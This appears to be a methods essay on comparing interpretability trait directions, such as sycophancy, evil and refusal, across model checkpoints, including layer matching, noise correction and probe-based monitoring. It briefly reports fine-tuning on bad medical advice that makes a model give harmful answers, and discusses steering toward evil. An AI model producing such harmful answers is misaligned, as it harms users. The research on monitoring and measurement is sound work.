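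A direction can be a good match and still have a weak effect on the Instruct model. At the same layer and strength, the evil vector from the 29-billion-token checkpoint added 11.9 points in the model trained only with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) after pretraining, but 1.4 points in the Instruct model. Later post-training seems to have made the model harder to push toward evil.

The successful transfers support the assumption of shared coordinates, because steering strongly in an arbitrary direction doesn't have the same effect. Steering five pretraining checkpoints with random directions, or with directions from shuffled labels, left the trait scores near zero, while the real vectors did three to ten times better.

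The transfers are much weaker evidence about depth, because a vector can steer fairly well a few layers away from its best position. The pushes were also large, at half the typical length of an activation. Even if a push has a cosine of only 0.3 with the final direction, its component along that direction is 15% of the activation's length. That could be enough to change behaviour, so a transfer could succeed despite a large rotation, a change of depth or both.

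The results for impoliteness show how a fixed layer can affect a conclusion. At layer 16, the SFT model's own impolite vector added only 2.5 points, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues infer that SFT suppresses this trait. But in the transfer experiment, which used layer 20 and steered 1.5 times as strongly, the vector from the end of pretraining added 20 points to the same SFT model. SFT may have suppressed impoliteness or made it harder to extract or steer at layer 16. A steering sweep of the SFT model would help distinguish these explanations.

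The same study repeated the analysis on another open model, Apertus-8B, and found less drift. The directions may already have settled by that model's earliest public checkpoint, which comes 1.4% of the way through pretraining.

### Truth and refusal before and after post-training

The best support for a fixed layer comes from *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li et al., 2025), a study of factual truth that compared base models with their SFT and instruct versions, mainly in the Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B families. Du, Li and colleagues first patched activations from true statements into matching false ones, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", at every layer and token. They then recorded how far the answer moved from "FALSE" toward "TRUE".

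The resulting maps were almost the same before and after post-training. For each of seven sets of statements in the Llama family, the base and post-trained models' maps had a correlation of at least 0.979. The truth directions extracted from the two models at the layer where patching had the strongest effect were also highly similar, and each could steer the other model.

This is a good order because the causal maps justify using a fixed layer before anyone computes a cosine. The maps are fairly coarse, though. Du and colleagues set all weaker effects to zero, and in some sets of statements individual cells still differed by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A large shift in depth would have been obvious, but a shift of one layer might not have been.

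For refusal, by contrast, the base and post-trained directions were dissimilar, and steering the post-trained model with the base model's direction had limited success. The post-trained model's direction did work in the base model. If post-training had scrambled the coordinates, transfer should have failed both ways, so a real change in the refusal direction is more likely. Such a change makes sense because base models mostly lack refusal behaviour.

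In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared refusal directions at every layer instead of just one. They fine-tuned the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways: ordinary SFT, SFT on answers that first reason about whether a request is safe, and ORPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. All three methods turned the refusal direction away from the base model's. The directions from ordinary SFT and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the direction from SFT with reasoning.

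The similarity between the trait directions depended on the layer. In Gemma, the directions from all three methods partly converged in layers 13 to 21, and the cosine similarity between the SFT and ORPO directions then fell from 0.8 to 0.72 in the late layers. In Qwen, only the SFT and ORPO directions converged in the middle layers. A researcher who compared Qwen's three versions at a single early layer would have missed this similarity.

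The strength of the refusal signal also varied with depth. Nguyen and colleagues divided the length of each refusal vector by the typical length of the activations at that layer. In Llama and Qwen, this relative length peaked between layers 22 and 30 for SFT and ORPO, but rose gradually through the whole network after reasoning-based training. The reasoning-trained version therefore has no obvious single layer to match with the peak in the others.

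These comparisons pair layers with the same number, so they can't show whether layer 20 of one version resembles layer 24 of another. The SFT runs used 20,000 examples, mostly harmless instructions, while ORPO used 11,179 prompts from a safety dataset, so some of the differences that the researchers attribute to the training method may come from the data.

### Frozen probes at many layers

Another way to avoid depending on one layer is to average over many. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* to measure how fine-tuning on invented documents affects a model's other beliefs. Documents about a fictional AI company, for example, can make the model believe that the company exists. The researchers tested whether the model also starts to believe in unrelated fictions, such as Harry Potter.

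They trained truth probes on the unmodified models, using 1,600 true and false statements about cities, numbers, translations and general facts. They trained one probe at every layer at least 40% of the way up, for a total of 25 probes in Qwen3-14B and 49 in Llama-3.3-70B. They then froze the probes, applied them to the fine-tuned models and averaged the results over layers.

In Qwen, the frozen probes separated real entities from fictional and made-up ones with an AUROC of 0.84 before fine-tuning and 0.65 after the usual fine-tuning on the post-trained model. In Llama, the AUROC hardly changed, from 0.84 to 0.82.

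A drop like the one in Qwen could mean that the model's beliefs changed, or only that the probes no longer fit its activations. To check, the researchers applied the same probes to the original kinds of statement. After the usual fine-tuning, the AUROC on these statements was still at least 0.968 for each of the four trained behaviours, so the probes still worked and the drop was mostly specific to the entities. A study of sycophancy could likewise test whether frozen probes for other concepts still work in the later checkpoint.

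Averaging over layers reduces the effect of choosing one unlucky layer, but it doesn't match layers. Each probe stays at its own layer number, so the average combines 25 fixed-layer comparisons. If every concept moved down by two layers, every probe would be at the wrong layer. The probes are still accurate on ordinary statements, which is evidence against a large shift of that kind here.

The rule for choosing layers was also a weak filter, and it appears to have kept every layer that was deep enough. Nutter and colleagues kept a probe if its AUROC on its own training statements was at least 0.95. With 1,600 statements and thousands of dimensions, a linear probe can reach that score by memorising. A more demanding test trained the probes on three kinds of statement and scored them on the fourth. The average score in Qwen was still 0.947, but the weakest layer averaged 0.833.

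Prompt format mattered almost as much as fine-tuning. On the original statements, the probes in the fine-tuned Qwen models scored about 0.98 without chat formatting. They averaged between 0.87 and 0.90 under the three prompt set-ups used for serving the model.

### Why the active persona has to stay the same

A trait vector also depends on the character the model is playing when a researcher extracts it. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* extracts the same traits under different prompted personas and finds that the vectors, including the one for assertiveness, differ between personas. These differences affect how well the vectors steer and how well probes work.

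*Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes a related result by Gilg and colleagues for a vector that encodes how much a model likes a task. In the default assistant, the vector responds strongly to creative writing and weakly to writing a phishing email. When the model plays an evil character, the same vector responds strongly to phishing. Lampinen and colleagues found that a direction for true and false claims also follows the current persona.

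All of this happens within one set of weights, and it causes a particular problem for comparisons across post-training. A chat model has a default assistant persona that a base model lacks, so the same neutral prompt can elicit different characters from the two checkpoints. Their sycophancy vectors would then differ even if each character's version of the trait had stayed the same, and layer matching can't correct for that difference.

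It is better to specify the character in the prompt for both checkpoints, and to extract the trait under two or three characters in each. Suppose the sycophancy vectors for a teacher and a salesperson have a cosine of 0.60 in the earlier checkpoint. If the character is not fixed and the cosine between checkpoints is 0.62, the difference is no larger than a change of character can produce.

### A procedure for two checkpoints

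A comparison that allows for changes in depth could go as follows:

1. Fix the prompts, persona, chat format and token positions. Run one set of sycophantic and honest answers through both checkpoints, and divide it by prompt into a selection set and a reporting set.
2. Record the activations at every layer, compute a direction at each and train new probes in each checkpoint. This gives two layer profiles.
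3. Compute the cosine between every layer of the earlier checkpoint and every layer of the later one, then do the same within each checkpoint.
4. Steer both checkpoints at each layer, with a push that is the same fraction of the local activation length.
5. Choose the matching layer on the selection set with a rule written down in advance. The rule should allow a block of layers, or no match at all, as the answer.
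6. On the reporting set, give the fixed-layer cosine and the matched cosine together.

The first three steps take little compute because one pass through the model produces the activations at every layer. *Neural Transparency* (2025), which extracts trait vectors from a small Llama model, stores each response's average activation at every layer this way. A sweep over directions then needs no extra text.

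Steering takes much more compute than reading. Moskvoretskii and colleagues generated 200 answers for each steering condition. At that rate, sweeping 32 layers at a single strength would need 6,400 answers for each trait and checkpoint, or about 435,000 for four traits and 17 checkpoints. For two checkpoints and one trait, it makes sense to steer only the layers near the proposed match. If the reading and steering profiles suggest different shifts, both are worth reporting, since the best layers for reading and for steering can differ.

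### Measuring noise and chance

Repeat extraction measures how much of a low cosine is due to noise. The researcher extracts the same direction twice from one checkpoint, using different texts, and computes the cosine between the two results. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are these repeat cosines for the two layers being compared, the noise ceiling is $\sqrt{r_A r_B}$, and the corrected cosine is the measured cosine divided by this ceiling. Each repeat extraction must use as many texts as the main comparison. If directions from two halves of a dataset have a cosine of 0.92, directions from two full-sized samples would have a cosine of about 0.96, so dividing by 0.92 would correct too much. The correction also assumes that the two checkpoints have independent errors. If the same texts are used for both, they share part of the error, and the corrected cosine can be too high or even exceed 1. One solution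 is to use different texts for each checkpoint, drawn from the same set of prompts.

Random directions are a weak baseline because nearly any real direction will have a higher cosine between checkpoints. Shuffled labels give a more informative baseline. The researcher randomly assigns the labels "sycophantic" and "honest" to the texts, uses the same assignment in both checkpoints, and computes a direction from it in each. This direction reflects accidental differences between the texts. If its cosine between checkpoints is 0.8, a cosine of 0.81 for the sycophancy direction only shows that the model represents these texts in much the same way as before.

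The search for a matching layer needs its own control. The original layer number is one of the candidates, so the best score on the selection set is always at least as high as the fixed-layer score. An increase in similarity after matching is therefore not a finding by itself.

Running the same search on unrelated concepts shows how large an increase to expect. Suppose a researcher searches for the best layer for 20 other concepts, such as past tense, formality and French. If sycophancy has the largest increase of the 21 concepts, that would happen by chance about 5% of the time. If most of the other concepts increase by about as much, the increase isn't specific to sycophancy.

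### Correcting for rotated coordinates

Training can rotate all the activations at a layer together, which turns every concept direction but leaves the relations between concepts the same. This may have happened between the two versions of Qwen3-0.6B that Nabi compared, since activations for identical prompts also changed considerably.

Orthogonal alignment estimates the shared rotation and removes it. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the activations for the same neutral texts at one layer of each checkpoint, with one row per token and the averages subtracted. The alignment is the rotation (or reflection) $Q$ that brings them closest together:

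$$Q = \arg\min_{Q^\top Q = I} \|XQ - Y\|_F.$$

If $X^\top Y = U S V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition, the solution is $Q = UV^\top$. The researcher then computes the cosine between $Q^\top v^A$ and $v^B$.

Alignment can hide the change under study. A rotation in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million free parameters, and for any two directions, some rotation maps one exactly onto the other. If the texts used to fit $Q$ include sycophantic ones, $Q$ can map the old sycophancy direction to the new one. The texts should therefore be neutral, and there should be far more tokens than dimensions, because otherwise part of $Q$ is arbitrary.

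Even a well-fitted alignment can remove real changes in the model. If post-training rotated the sycophancy, politeness and warmth directions together, so that later layers respond to them less, alignment would hide that change. It can also blur differences between layers, because directions rotate from one layer to the next, and $Q$ would undo some of that rotation when it aligns layer 16 with layer 14. A comparison should therefore include both the aligned and original cosines.

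Two further tests help interpret the result. If the aligned vector steers the later checkpoint better than the original vector does, the coordinates probably rotated. The second test compares the angle between two concepts within each checkpoint, which needs no alignment. If the cosine between sycophancy and politeness rises from 0.2 to 0.5 during fine-tuning, a shared rotation can't be the reason, because it would leave that angle unchanged.

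### A worked case

The following numbers are invented. A researcher compares sycophancy directions in a 32-layer model before and after fine-tuning. At layer 16 of both checkpoints, the directions have a cosine of 0.62. The best match for layer 16 of the earlier checkpoint is layer 14 of the later one, with a cosine of 0.81. Repeating the extraction within each checkpoint gives a cosine of 0.92, so the noise ceiling is also 0.92. Within the earlier checkpoint, the directions at layers 14 and 16 have a cosine of 0.86. All the comparisons use separate, equally sized samples of texts.

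| Comparison | Measured cosine | Corrected for noise | Corrected angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier layer 16, later layer 16 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 48° |
| Earlier layer 16, later layer 14 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 28° |
| Earlier layer 16, earlier layer 14 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 21° |

Noise explains little of the fixed-layer result. An unchanged direction would have scored about 0.92, and the correction only raises 0.62 to 0.67.

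Matching layers makes the change look much smaller but doesn't remove it. Even at the best match, between layer 16 and layer 14, the corrected cosine is 0.88, so the sycophancy directions differ by 28 degrees. If the direction had only moved from layer 16 to layer 14, the cosine would be close to 1.

Within the earlier checkpoint, the directions at layers 14 and 16 already have a cosine of 0.86, which weakens the case that the direction moved between layers. If fine-tuning had changed nothing, the earlier layer 16 and the later layer 14 would also have scored 0.86. Their matched score is slightly lower, at 0.81, so it isn't evidence that anything moved. Fine-tuning may have left layer 14 nearly unchanged and altered what layers 15 and 16 add to the residual stream. The later layer 14 would then be the best match for the earlier layer 16 only because it still resembles the earlier layer 14.

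A two-layer shift is also too small to explain the fixed-layer cosine of 0.62. If the direction turns about as much between layers 16 and 18 as between layers 14 and 16, a shift alone would have lowered the cosine from 0.92 to about 0.86.

The most useful number to add is the cosine between layer 14 of the earlier checkpoint and layer 14 of the later one. Given the three angles in the table, its corrected value could be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.99. A value near 0.99 would mean that layer 14 barely changed and that the difference arises in higher layers. A value near 0.65 would mean that layer 14 changed about as much as layer 16, which fits a concept that moved to lower layers. In that case, earlier layer 18 should also match later layer 16, and earlier layer 14 should match later layer 12. A whole line of high scores next to the diagonal would be hard to explain without such a shift, but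 a single one is weak evidence.

For now, the researcher can say that the direction at layer 16 turned by about 48 degrees and that a closer counterpart exists at layer 14. The data do not establish that sycophancy moved two layers.

### How the search raises the score

The matched cosine of 0.81 is also probably slightly too high. Suppose layers 12 to 15 of the later checkpoint all have a true cosine of 0.79, and each estimate has an independent error of 0.02. The highest of the four estimates would average 0.81. Layer 14 would have scored highest by chance, and its cosine on new texts would average 0.79.

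Searching more layers increases this inflation, as it does in a layer sweep. With the same error and 32 equally good layers, the best measured score would average about 0.04 above the true score. The inflation always favours the matched result over the fixed one.

Choosing the layer on the selection set and scoring it on the reporting set removes this bias. The matched score can then fall below the fixed-layer score, which makes the comparison fair. In this example, the gain from 0.62 to 0.81 is much too large to be luck, but the choice of layer 14 over layer 13 or 15 could be, so it would be more accurate to report the whole block from layer 12 to layer 15.

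### Reasons to keep the layer fixed

Comparing directions at a fixed layer is simple and needs no search. Anyone can repeat the comparison, and the researcher can't raise the similarity by trying more layers. A fixed layer is most useful when a study covers many checkpoints, because near ties between layers could make the best-matching layer change from one checkpoint to the next.

Shared ancestry also makes the fixed layer a reasonable starting point. Du and colleagues found that their causal maps barely changed with post-training. In their main experiment, Nutter and colleagues trained a weight update on a base model and added it, layer by layer, to the post-trained version, a method they call grafting. The grafted Qwen model gave the invented companies and products a 98% chance of being real, compared with 95% when the researchers trained the post-trained model directly. An update learned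 at one layer of the base model therefore still worked at the same layer number after post-training, without layer matching.

Grafting worked less well for training that changed the model's persona. The researchers fine-tuned on bad medical advice in chat format, which can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Training the post-trained model directly produced such answers 15% of the time. The grafted update produced almost none at normal strength and about as many as direct training at three times the strength. Its layers still had the right kind of effect, but the base and post-trained weights fit together less well than they had for beliefs. Trait directions are closer to personas than to facts, so this is a reason to check how well the layers match before comparing them.

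Sometimes comparing at a fixed layer is the right choice. A company that monitors a model with a sycophancy probe at layer 16 needs to know whether the probe still works there after an update. If it doesn't, finding a better match at layer 14 helps with the repair, but the original probe has still failed.
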